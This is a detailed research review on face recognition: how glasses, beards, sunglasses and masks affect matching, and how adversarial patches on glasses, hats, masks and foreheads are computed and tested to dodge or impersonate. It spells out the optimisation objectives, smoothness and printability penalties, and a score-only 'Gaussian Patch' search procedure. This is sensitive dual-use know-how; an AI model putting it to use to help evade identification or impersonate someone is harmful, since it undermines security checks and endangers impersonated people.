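*Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that master faces come from crowded parts of the embedding space, where a recogniser places many people close together. When the researchers simulated showing master faces to a camera, the faces generally still matched several people. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) found that master faces sometimes worked on recognisers and photographs other than those used to make them.

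The evidence against master faces comes from tests on newer recognisers. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested images published by two research groups on six recognisers, including ArcFace. At the same false match rate of one in 1,000, the images matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people in three collections, with scores like those of ordinary strangers.

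The images did no better on Labeled Faces in the Wild, even though both groups had used much of that collection to make them. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that master faces exploit the weaknesses of one particular recogniser. But they didn't make new master faces for the newer recognisers, so an attacker with access to one of these models might still find some.

Terhörst and colleagues also give a geometric reason to expect master faces to become less effective. If a recogniser keeps everyone far enough apart to avoid false matches, only a limited number of people can fit around any one point. By their estimate, as embeddings get longer, that number grows much more slowly than the number of people who fit in the whole space. With embeddings of 128 or 512 numbers, even the best possible master face would match a negligible share of people. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated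 from embeddings of 3 to 10 numbers and assumed a perfect recogniser, while real recognisers still place some strangers close together.

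## How much do ordinary glasses, beards, make-up and masks disturb recognition?

Ordinary glasses, beards and masks can lower the similarity a recogniser computes between two photographs of one person, so a look designed to fool software has to disturb recognition more than they do. If patterned glasses stop a system from recognising someone, plain glasses of the same size might have done so too. For the same reason, Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared the computed face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage* with random patterns.

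### Which parts of a face matter most

The most direct way to measure how much a part of the face matters is to cover it and see how much worse recognition becomes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, using networks trained to name 512 people. The networks named 86.5% of uncovered faces correctly. The researchers then blanked out one part at a time, or a random area of the same size.

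| Part blanked out | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Eyebrows | 43.0 |
| Eyes | 30.1 |
| Mouth | 20.3 |
| Nose | 14.5 |
| Random area | 6.0 |

Blanking the eyebrows reduced accuracy the most, even though that blank covered only about 3% of the picture, half as much as the others. The parts ranked in the same order with other network designs and training losses. Blanking all four parts cut accuracy to about 9%.

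However, blurring the eyebrows disturbed recognition less than blurring the eyes, mouth or nose. A blurred eyebrow is still a dark band in the right place, so the networks may have relied on the presence of eyebrows more than on their detail. Each network trained on only about 36,000 photographs and identified only people it had trained on, so the exact figures may not hold for a recogniser that compares people outside its training data.

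People rely on some of the same features. *Reverse engineering the face space* (Abudarham and Yovel, 2016) found that people easily notice differences in hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, even when the head turns. They are worse at judging the distance between the eyes, face proportions, mouth size and nose shape. Changing five of the easily noticed features made people take the altered face for someone else, but changing five of the others didn't.

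In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel (2021) then ran the altered faces through a network trained on 1,000 people. Changing the features that matter to people for recognition also moved the embedding further than changing the others. They claim only that whatever the network measures varies with these features, not that it measures eyebrow thickness itself. The main comparison changed several features at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

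The spacing of facial features may affect networks more than these results suggest. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, or changed the distance between nose and mouth. This altered the embeddings of two networks more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's did. The comparison depends on how large each change was, but it suggests a limit to what styling can do, because make-up and hair don't change the spacing of the features.

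### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map, or saliency map, estimates the importance of every spot in a picture at once. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made heat maps for 1,000 celebrities and nine recognisers. Their method compares two photographs of the same person and calculates how strongly the comparison responds to small changes in the outputs of an early layer. The heat at each spot is

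heat = Σₖ max(0, *g*ₖ) × *A*ₖ

where *A*ₖ is the output of filter *k* at that spot and *g*ₖ measures how the comparison responds to it. A negative total counts as zero.

Heat maps showed that all nine recognisers responded to almost the whole face. Of the hottest 1% of pixels, 19% to 30% lay on the nose, yet when Zhang and colleagues covered parts of the face, covering the nose harmed recognition least. They also made heat maps, in which the eyebrows were coolest, although covering them harmed recognition most. A heat map shows where a network responds in the picture it receives, but doesn't show how well the network would manage without that part.

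Heat maps are also easy to misread. In one of Borsukiewicz and colleagues' examples, 88% of the hottest area lay on the nose, but a more sensitive setting revealed thousands of other pixels, each about a tenth as strong. Someone who looked only at the hottest area would wrongly conclude that the recogniser ignored most of the face.

The maps differed between people. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps), the average overlap was 0.20 to 0.57 for two photographs of the same person and 0.04 to 0.13 for different people. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers first aligned each person's photographs with one another. The maps also varied between photographs of the same person. For one celebrity, the nose's share of the hottest pixels ranged from 4% to 44%.

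To check that the maps had found important places, Borsukiewicz and colleagues blackened the hottest pixels and compared the result with blackening random ones.

| Share of picture blackened | Fall in similarity, hottest pixels | Fall in similarity, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.264 | 0.102 |
| 10% | 0.337 | 0.167 |

The positions came from one recogniser's maps but also worked better than random ones on the other eight recognisers. Before any blackening, two photographs of the same person had an average similarity of about 0.47. With the threshold of 0.3 from Emma's example, an average pair would still match after losing the hottest 1% of pixels, but not after losing the hottest 10%. Blackening 10% at random would bring the similarity close to the threshold. Covering enough of a face can therefore prevent a match without any special pattern.

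### Why eyebrows matter more than hairstyles

A change of hairstyle can mislead people comparing photographs of faces. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), some volunteers sorting photographs of suspects saw a suspect with braids and then rejected genuine photographs of the same person with closely cropped hair. The paper reports this observation without measuring how often it happened.

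A recogniser receives much less of the hair, because cropping the aligned picture removes most of what surrounds the face. Hair outside the crop can't affect the embedding. Looser crops leave some hair, but it accounted for only 1% to 9% of the hottest pixels for the ten people whose results Borsukiewicz and colleagues list.

The eyes and eyebrows, by contrast, appear in nearly the same place in every crop, so a fringe that hides the eyebrows affects recognition more as a mask would than as a haircut would. Abudarham and Yovel list hair as an important feature because people usually see the whole head.

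### Beards and moustaches

A beard is harder to crop out. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, compared well-lit, posed photographs of about 17,700 men with and without facial hair. They report d-prime, which measures how far apart the scores for same-person pairs and different-person pairs lie:

*d*′ = (mean same-person score − mean different-person score) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

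Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A higher d-prime means the system separates the two sets more easily. The ArcFace scores for front and side views mentioned earlier, with means of 0.49 and 0.08, give a d-prime of about 2.8. The table shows results for a recogniser trained on about half a million photographs.

| Photographs compared | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
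| Both clean-shaven | 6.20 | 6.86 |
| One clean-shaven, one with facial hair | 6.29 | 6.11 |
| Both with facial hair | 7.10 | 6.82 |

White men were hardest to match when only one photograph showed facial hair. For Black men, such pairs were about as easy to match as two clean-shaven photographs, but harder than two photographs with facial hair. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the fall from 6.86 to 6.11 for White men would raise the error rate from about 3 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, so almost all the men would still match their own photographs.

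Training on more photographs improved every result but did not close the gap. Even with 12 million training photographs, the recogniser did worst on White men who had facial hair in only one of the two photographs being compared. Ozturk and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that moustaches, despite covering a smaller area, affect recognition more than hair on the chin.

### Glasses and sunglasses

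Dark glasses hide the eyes and often the eyebrows. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an app to add sunglasses to 15,088 good-quality photographs, so each edited photograph differed from its original only in the sunglasses. They then searched for each person in a gallery of older photographs without sunglasses. The table shows how often the top match was the wrong person.

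| Change to the searched photograph | AdaFace, women | AdaFace, men | ArcFace, women | ArcFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blur | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sunglasses and blur | 4.5% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

Sunglasses alone rarely changed the top match, but they reduced the right person's lead over the best wrong match by about 0.19 on the similarity scale. Blur reduced it by about the same amount, and the two together by about 0.37. The lead in a clear photograph could survive one of these reductions, but not always both. Sunglasses are therefore more likely to change the top match in surveillance pictures, which are often blurred already.

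The gallery held only 575 people of each sex, all of them White, and a larger one would contain more lookalikes. The test also didn't set a threshold for a match, and a lower score can fall below one even when the right person stays at the top of the list. Real sunglasses may disturb recognition more than the digital ones, since they lowered similarity further in a smaller check, perhaps because of bright reflections.

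Tian and colleagues didn't test clear spectacles, which leave the eyes visible, but recognisers do respond to them. In Borsukiewicz and colleagues' table, spectacles accounted for 15% of the hottest pixels for one of the ten people. Terhörst and colleagues could usually tell from an embedding whether someone wore glasses. Neither result shows how often spectacles prevent a match.

### Everyday make-up

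There is less evidence on everyday make-up. Tian and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Wang and Kumar in which disguises made recognition much less accurate, but a disguise changes a face far more than ordinary make-up does. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that blackening the hottest 1% of pixels lowered similarity by 0.125 for women and 0.104 for men. They suggest that women's make-up and hairstyles vary more between photographs, which could make matching less secure to begin with, but they didn't test this.

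Ordinary benchmarks give a rough upper limit on how much everyday styling disturbs recognition. The celebrities in Labeled Faces in the Wild changed their make-up, hair and glasses between pictures, yet ArcFace judged 99.5% of pairs correctly. If everyday make-up often defeated recognisers, the error rate would probably be higher. However, the collection is mostly men, so this result could understate the effect on people who wear a lot of make-up.

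### Medical masks

Medical masks cover far more of the face than glasses do. In July 2020, NIST published its first large test of face recognition with masks, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020). The researchers digitally added masks to border-crossing photographs and used 89 recognisers to compare the masked images with unmasked application photographs. Developers had submitted all 89 recognisers before the pandemic.

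With thresholds set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons, the most accurate recognisers missed about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people in the largest masks, which hid around 70% of the face. Other recognisers that missed under 1% of people without masks missed 20% to 50% with them.

Developers adapted quickly to masks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, November 2020) reported on 65 newer recognisers. The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than before, and some developers had cut theirs to a tenth of its earlier level. The table shows the median recogniser's miss rate with masks as a multiple of its rate without them.

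| Top of the mask | Software from before the pandemic | Newer software |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Over the nose | 25 times | 20 times |
| Near the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

These rates include cases where the detector failed to find the masked face, so the recogniser didn't cause every error. Many of the newer recognisers made more errors with black or red masks than with white or light-blue ones, and wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many misses as rounder ones.

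A mask in only one of the two photographs helped people dodge recognition, but it didn't help them impersonate others, because it usually made false matches slightly rarer. When both photographs showed masks, most recognisers produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, because the masks hid differences between people and added a feature they shared.

The figures describe software from 2020, and recognisers have since improved on ordinary photographs. The figures also cover only digital masks in a single plain colour, so they don't show how masks printed with computed patterns would affect recognition. With plain masks, the best recognisers of 2020 still matched about 95% of people whose faces were mostly covered.

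### How varied photographs teach a network to ignore styling

If a man has a beard in only some of his training photographs, a margin loss still pulls them all towards one centre, so the network does better by relying on something else, such as his eyes. If he has a beard in every photograph, the beard helps identify him, and training does not teach the network to ignore it.

Ozturk and colleagues tested this by training recognisers on 12 photographs of each of 5,000 men and the same 60,000 photographs of women. The table shows d-prime for White men who had facial hair in only one of the two photographs compared.

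| Training photographs of each man | d-prime |
|---|---|
| 12 with facial hair | 4.52 |
| 12 clean-shaven | 4.76 |
| 6 of each | 5.00 |

Recognisers trained on each man both with and without facial hair did better than those trained on some men who always had facial hair and others who never did.

The same principle applies to turning the head. Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, trained networks on 64 datasets, which ranged from 2 to 1,000 people and from 1 to 300 photographs per person. With fewer than five photographs per person, accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild never exceeded 75%, even with 1,000 people. Networks trained on too little data represented two people facing the same way as more similar than two views of one person. With 500 or more people, ten photographs of each were enough to reverse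 this. As the networks improved, they also became more sensitive to the features on Abudarham and Yovel's list.

Developers can add the kinds of pictures that a training set lacks. Tian and colleagues found about 116,000 pictures with dark glasses in WebFace4M, a collection of some 4 million. In a smaller training set, they raised the share of such pictures from 0% to 23%. The rate of wrong top matches for women in sunglasses fell by 43%, or by 57% when the added pictures were computer-generated, and the errors for men disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

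Training can teach a network to rely more on the parts of the face that glasses leave visible, though it can't restore what they hide. A look that disrupts recognition mainly because it is rare in the training photographs may therefore stop working once developers add enough examples of it.

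## How is an adversarial patch made, and does it work when worn?

An adversarial patch hides part of the face, as sunglasses and masks do, but its computed pattern also moves the wearer's embedding. Researchers have printed such patterns on glasses, hats, masks and forehead stickers, and many of them stopped a recogniser from matching the wearer. Some studies had no plain or random pattern for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the face.

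### Computing the pattern

To make an adversarial patch, a program adjusts the patch's pixels while keeping the recogniser's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit the photographs. The program starts by pasting a plain patch onto a digital photograph of the wearer. It then computes the embedding, calculates how a small change to each patch pixel would alter a similarity score, and shifts all those pixels slightly to move the score in the direction the attacker wants. It repeats these calculations and adjustments hundreds or thousands of times.

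For dodging, the program looks for the patch *p* that makes this similarity as low as possible:

cos(*f*(*x* ⊕ *p*), *s*)

Here *x* is a photograph of the wearer, *x* ⊕ *p* is the same photograph with the patch pasted on, *f* gives the embedding, and *s* is the wearer's stored embedding. For impersonation, the program replaces *s* with the target's stored embedding and maximizes the similarity.

The patch can cover only part of the picture. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) represents this limit by multiplying every proposed change by a mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros. If the proposed changes to three pixels are 40, −25 and 60, and the mask values are 0, 1 and 1, the actual changes are 0, −25 and 60.

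*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed why a wearable attack must be confined to a small area, even though this makes the task harder. When the program could alter the whole face, every digital attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much, which would hide such a faint change. The researchers therefore confined the pattern to the frames of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the picture, and let it change those pixels as much as necessary. In digital tests, dodging still always succeeded, and impersonation succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts.

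### From the screen to the face

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail on the next, because the wearer has moved or the light has changed. The usual remedy is to paste the patch onto many photographs, vary its position, angle, size and brightness, and minimise the average similarity. The table shows two hypothetical patterns for a system with a threshold of 0.3.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | Average similarity |
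|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A program that used only the first photograph would choose the first pattern, which fails when the wearer turns or the light dims. Averaging over the photographs leads the program to choose the second pattern, which works in all three conditions.

The simulation has to resemble what will happen to the real object. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues modelled how brighter or dimmer light changes the colours printed on a pair of glasses. The wearer dodged recognition in 88% of video frames with these glasses, but in only 40% with glasses made without the lighting model. These results come from one person, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

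The second addition is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, called total variation:

TV(*p*) = Σ √( (*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*+1, *j*))² + (*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*, *j*+1))² )

Here *p*(*i*, *j*) is the value of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. In a single row, the pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 have a total variation of 3, while 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 have a total variation of 1. A camera blurs fine detail, and the software then shrinks the face, often to 112 by 112 pixels. Both steps blend neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern of light and dark dots can turn grey. Smooth patterns also look less odd to people.

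There is little direct evidence of how much smoothness helps. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed patches on a phone held near the mouth. They argued that the smoothness penalty is less necessary on a screen than in print. Patches computed with the penalty still fooled a commercial camera in 56% of trials, against 48% without it. With only 125 trials of each kind by five people, that difference could be due to chance.

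The third addition deals with colour, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Sharif and colleagues' 2016 method gives each colour *c* in the pattern a non-printability score:

NPS(*c*) = |*c* − *q*₁| × |*c* − *q*₂| × … × |*c* − *q*ₙ|

where *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are colours that the printer can make. If *c* is one of them, one of the differences is zero and so is the whole score. The complete task for dodging is then to minimise

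average similarity + λ × TV + κ × NPS

where λ and κ set how much smoothness and printability count. Raising them makes the pattern easier to reproduce but leaves less freedom to lower the similarity.

Researchers disagree about whether the colour penalty is useful. In the 2019 study, Sharif and colleagues found that the odds of success were about two thirds lower for the least printable patterns than for the most printable, and that some impersonations failed because many pixels were almost pure black or white. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) dropped the penalty because it made no difference to their results. Others avoid the problem by using only shades of grey.

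### Glasses that change the wearer's name

The 2016 glasses were the first well-known wearable attack on a neural recogniser. Sharif and colleagues glued printed paper fronts onto real frames, and three of the researchers wore them in a room without outside windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

The attack was white-box. Unlike ArcFace, the two recognisers had each learned to name a fixed set of people, 10 in one case and 143 in the other, and both sets included the three wearers. Dodging therefore meant that the software gave the photograph any name but the wearer's. Without the glasses, the software named every photograph of the wearers correctly. The last column counts only impersonations in which the software's confidence passed a threshold.

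| People the recogniser knew | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | B | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | C | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture, to get his results on the smaller recogniser. With the standard frames, he didn't dodge it in any photograph. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because he was the only person in the training data who wore glasses, so the recogniser associated glasses with him.

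The 2016 experiment did not test plain frames. The 2019 study partly did so by digitally adding ordinary glasses to photographs. The glasses made a similar ten-person recogniser give the wrong name 8% of the time, and a 143-person recogniser 27% of the time. After the researchers added pictures with glasses to the training data, these rates fell to 5% or less. Some of the success in 2016 may therefore have come simply from wearing glasses.

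Sharif and colleagues designed the new glasses with two neural networks. One learned to distinguish generated designs from photographs of real glasses, and the other learned to generate designs that passed as real to the first network and also fooled the face recogniser. The same three researchers tested the glasses by wearing them on camera against four recognisers. On average, the new glasses let wearers dodge recognition in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonate someone else in 70%, compared with 31%.

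The dodging averages combine very different results for the three wearers. The new method raised the average from 9% to 95% for the man called C in the table, but only from 95% to 99% for the other two. The 2016 method already worked well for those two, so the main advance was a design that also worked for C, whom the recognisers had probably learned to associate with glasses.

The average for impersonation is inflated because the researchers picked a new target at random when an attempt failed. One wearer needed four targets. Only about 37% of frames passed the threshold for a confident match. Turning the head 10 degrees to the side also roughly halved the odds of success against two of the recognisers.

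### A hat sticker and grey patches against ArcFace

In 2019, Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace with a rectangular colour sticker on the front of a hat. Before pasting the sticker onto a photograph, their program simulated how it would bend and tilt on the hat, and varied both slightly to allow for errors.

The researchers computed a separate sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36 and photographed each person wearing theirs on a hat, from the front and in even light. They also photographed everyone in the hat without a sticker, to separate the sticker's effect from the hat's. The sticker usually lowered the wearer's similarity to their own stored photograph by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The effect was smallest for the two children under ten, who had scored lower to begin with.

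Four of the ten then repeated the test with their heads tilted or turned and in different light. The stickers still lowered similarity, though less than before. They worked best when the wearer leaned forward, which showed the camera more of the sticker.

The stickers often looked like a pair of raised eyebrows, although nobody had specified that shape. The program also moved the sticker down towards the eyes whenever possible. Both results fit the finding that covering the eyebrows harmed recognition more than covering any other feature.

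Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, tried impersonation on the same ArcFace model. Two of the researchers acted as attackers and wore grey patterns on large glasses, the forehead or the nose. They chose grey because printers and cameras distort colours. Before the attack, an attacker's similarity to their own photograph was 0.65 to 0.70, and their similarity to the target was below 0.30.

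With the patterned glasses, the similarity to the target reached 0.65 on the photographs used to compute the pattern, 0.45 when the researchers pasted the pattern onto new photographs, and 0.36 when someone wore the printed version. Switching to new photographs therefore weakened the attack more than printing and wearing the glasses did. The forehead patch reached 0.39 when worn, while the nose patch never worked outside the computer. Larger patches closer to the eyes generally did better.

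Whether the glasses count as a success depends entirely on the threshold. The attacker's similarity to their own photograph was still 0.31 when wearing them:

- At a threshold of 0.30, the system would match the attacker to both people.
- At 0.35, it would match only the target, so the attacker would both dodge and impersonate.
- At 0.38, it would match neither, so the attacker would only dodge.

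### One pattern for many wearers

Most of these patterns suit only the person they were made for. To make one that many people can wear, the program averages over people as well as poses:

average over people *i* of cos(*f*(*x*ᵢ ⊕ *p*), *s*ᵢ)

Each person's photograph *x*ᵢ is compared with that person's own stored embedding *s*ᵢ, and the program looks for one patch that lowers the average.

Sharif and colleagues tried this digitally in 2019 with glasses computed from photographs of 100 people. With a set of ten designs, 92% of the remaining people could dodge one recogniser and 94% could dodge another. A person counted as dodging a recogniser if any of the ten designs worked. The researchers chose the best ten using the test photographs, so these rates are probably a little high.

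Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough worn test for *Adversarial Mask*. They computed a pattern for a face mask from 500 photographs of 100 people, using a 3D model to fit the mask to each face. In digital tests, the pattern lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to 0.1. Masks tailored to each person lowered it only about 0.1 further.

The researchers then asked 15 men and 15 women to walk down a corridor towards a security camera, once without a mask and once in each of six masks. The recogniser was ArcFace, the same model the pattern was computed for. The match threshold was 0.38, which gave a false-match rate of 1%. The stored embeddings were computed partly from pictures with digitally added masks, which made dodging recognition harder.

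| Worn in the corridor | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask showing a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask showing a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.6% |

In the controls, a plain mask reduced recognition by about 22 percentage points, and a mask printed with an ordinary stranger's face reduced it by about twice as much. The computed pattern reduced it further by a roughly equal amount, which was most of the recognition that remained. The pattern resembled a man's lower face, even when the researchers computed it only from photographs of women.

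A real system has many frames of each person, so Zolfi and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 people the system identified as they walked. The system identified someone only after recognising them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames. It identified one person in the patterned fabric mask, but at least 25 in each control mask. The masks with a stranger's lower face had prevented recognition in about 70% of frames, but the system still identified most people wearing them because it needed only one such run of frames.

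### The Gaussian Patch: a search that needs only scores

All these worn patterns relied on access to a recogniser's weights. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the similarity score a recogniser returns for two photographs. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues had used scores from a commercial service to impersonate people digitally, but nobody wore those patterns.

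The new attack is called the Gaussian Patch because the program builds it from soft-edged grey spots whose shade follows a bell curve, or Gaussian. The patch is a rectangle for the forehead, and the search works like this:

1. Start with a blank patch.
2. Generate a batch of about 32 spots with random positions, shapes and shades.
3. Try each spot on the patch, with its mirror image on the other side, and get the similarity scores.
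4. Keep the spot that lowers the scores most, then go back to step 2.

The program never removes a spot, so an early choice can prevent further improvement. It therefore restarts periodically from a blank patch and saves the best pattern found so far. The whole search takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 requests for a score.

Soft grey spots make the pattern fairly smooth and easy to print, so the search needs no separate penalties for smoothness or printability. The search doesn't simulate changes in pose or light, but it uses two photographs of the same person, so the pattern has to work on both.

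Kaznacheev and colleagues first tested the patch digitally on Labeled Faces in the Wild and on CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs. They had computed the patch using only ArcFace's scores, not those of the other two recognisers. The table shows how often a person's similarity to their own photograph fell below the threshold. For the grafted forehead, they pasted on a piece of someone else's forehead.

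| Collection and recogniser | Plain rectangle | Grafted forehead | Gaussian Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, ArcFace | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, SphereFace | 29.4% | 58.1% | 98.9% |
| CelebA, ArcFace | 2.4% | 6.0% | 69.0% |
| CelebA, FaceNet | 23.8% | 64.3% | 86.9% |

(The paper describes the rectangle as grey in one place and as random noise in another.)

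On ArcFace, neither control had much effect, so nearly all of the 80.7% came from the computed pattern. The attack transferred from ArcFace to FaceNet and achieved 86.4% there, but a stranger's forehead alone achieved 68.2%, so the computed pattern added only about 18 percentage points. FaceNet appears easily disturbed by anything that looks like part of another face.

The researchers also changed one part of the design at a time. The figures are for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

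| Design | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Colour instead of grey | 70.1% | 58.2% |
| Not symmetrical | 65.4% | 68.5% |
| No fresh starts | 58.0% | 68.7% |

Grey most likely did better because the colour search had far more patterns to explore with the same number of attempts, although it could in principle have found every grey pattern too. The same argument applies to symmetry. Printing can't explain grey's advantage, because this test was digital.

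The patch worked best close to the eyes, as did the hat sticker and the grey forehead patch. Cutting off the bottom of the patch, near the eyebrows, removed almost all of its effect, while trimming the top made little difference.

To test the patch when worn, Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people for a minute each indoors and outdoors. The participants walked towards the camera and moved their heads by up to 15 degrees. The software compared each frame with one of the celebrity collections, to which the researchers had added ten photographs of each participant. A frame apparently counted as misidentified if a stranger's photographs scored higher than the participant's own.

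| Collection and light | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

Daylight didn't weaken the patch, even though the search didn't account for changes in light. The rates with CelebA may be higher just because it has more people, any of whom could score higher than the participant by chance.

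However, the researchers report no results for the same people without a patch or with a plain rectangle, so it is unclear how many frames the recognisers would have got wrong anyway. This matters most for FaceNet, because both controls easily disturbed it in the digital test.

ArcFace still ranked the right person first in 28% to 37% of frames, which would be about 430 to 550 frames in a one-minute video at 25 frames a second. In the corridor experiment, masks that left the wearer recognisable in about 30% of frames hid at most five of 30 people. The two studies counted recognition differently, but the comparison suggests that a system combining many frames could identify most people wearing a Gaussian Patch.

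The evidence that one pattern works for many wearers is stronger for the mask than for the patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues. They call their patch universal, meaning that anyone could wear it, but their search uses photographs of only one person, and they don't specify whether everyone in the tests wore the same pattern.

The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Ten people are too few to show how the patch works across different groups, and they didn't test it on commercial systems or transformer-based recognisers. They also didn't study the effect of the patch being slightly out of place or partly covered. They say the worn test took place in controlled indoor conditions, which doesn't fit the outdoor results they report. The patch is also obvious to anyone nearby because it is a bold grey rectangle on the forehead.

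### Why impersonation succeeded less often

In the studies where researchers wore patterns for both, dodging was more reliable than impersonation. In 2016, the lowest success rate for dodging was 80%, while two of the six impersonations worked in only 16% of photographs. In 2019, dodging succeeded 97% of the time on average and impersonation 70%, even though the researchers had several tries at finding a suitable target.

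The geometry of embeddings predicts this, because an impersonator's embedding has to move towards that of one particular person. Success also depends heavily on who that person is. Wearer B passed for a colleague in 88% of photographs but for the former US secretary of state Colin Powell in only 16%.

A confidence threshold widens the gap. Software that matches faces to a fixed set of people otherwise always returns one of them, so an impersonator succeeds whenever the target's score is the highest. With a threshold, that score must also be high enough to count as a match, and both of the 16% results fell to zero.

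The hat, the mask and the Gaussian Patch were designed only for dodging, so they don't show whether one pattern could make many wearers pass for the same person.

### Why success rates can't be ranked

Comparing the published rates is not enough to tell whether one accessory works better than another. The table shows what the dodging rates in the worn tests measured.

| Accessory | Wearers | Recogniser | What the rate counts | Rate |
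|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, 2016 | 3 | Names one of 10 or 143 people | Photographs with the wrong name | 80–100% |
| Generated glasses, 2019 | 3 | Names one of 10 or 143 people | Video frames with the wrong name | 97% |
| Hat sticker, 2019 | 10 | ArcFace | No rate given | – |
| Mask, 2021 | 30 | ArcFace, threshold 0.38 | People not identified during a walk | 97% |
| Gaussian Patch, 2025 | 10 | ArcFace | Video frames in which a stranger scored highest | 63–72% |

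The two 97% figures measure different things. One is a share of frames, and the other means that 29 of 30 people walked down a corridor without the system identifying them. The second is the harder test, because the system needs only a few good frames in a row to identify someone.

Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it would depend on the threshold. They note that suitable thresholds for ArcFace range from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches the system's owner accepts. At 0.823, the attackers in the grey-patch study would have gone unrecognized even without a patch, since their similarity to their own photographs was at most 0.70.

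An attack's success also depends on the recogniser and the size of the accessory. Tong and colleagues ran digital attacks on five recognisers and found that ArcFace tended to resist them better than the others, and that attacks using face masks were usually stronger than those using glasses or stickers. Comparing a high success rate for a mask on an older recogniser with a low rate for glasses on ArcFace is therefore a poor way to judge which method computes better patterns.

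Kaznacheev and colleagues list their 86.4% on FaceNet next to the 76.3% that an earlier team reported for a different kind of sticker. The earlier figure comes from that team's own experiment, so the ten-point gap may be due as much to differences between the experiments as to differences between the patches.

Testing several methods on the same people and camera makes the comparison fairer, but it can put some methods at a disadvantage. Leonenkova and colleagues ran such a test with the patterns shown on a phone held near the mouth. The Adversarial Mask method, which had hidden 29 of 30 people in the corridor test, succeeded in only 28% of trials. Its pattern was on a small flat screen instead of wrapped around the lower face, and the target was a commercial camera whose recogniser the researchers couldn't inspect. The result shows how much the method depends on its original conditions and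 doesn't disprove the corridor result.

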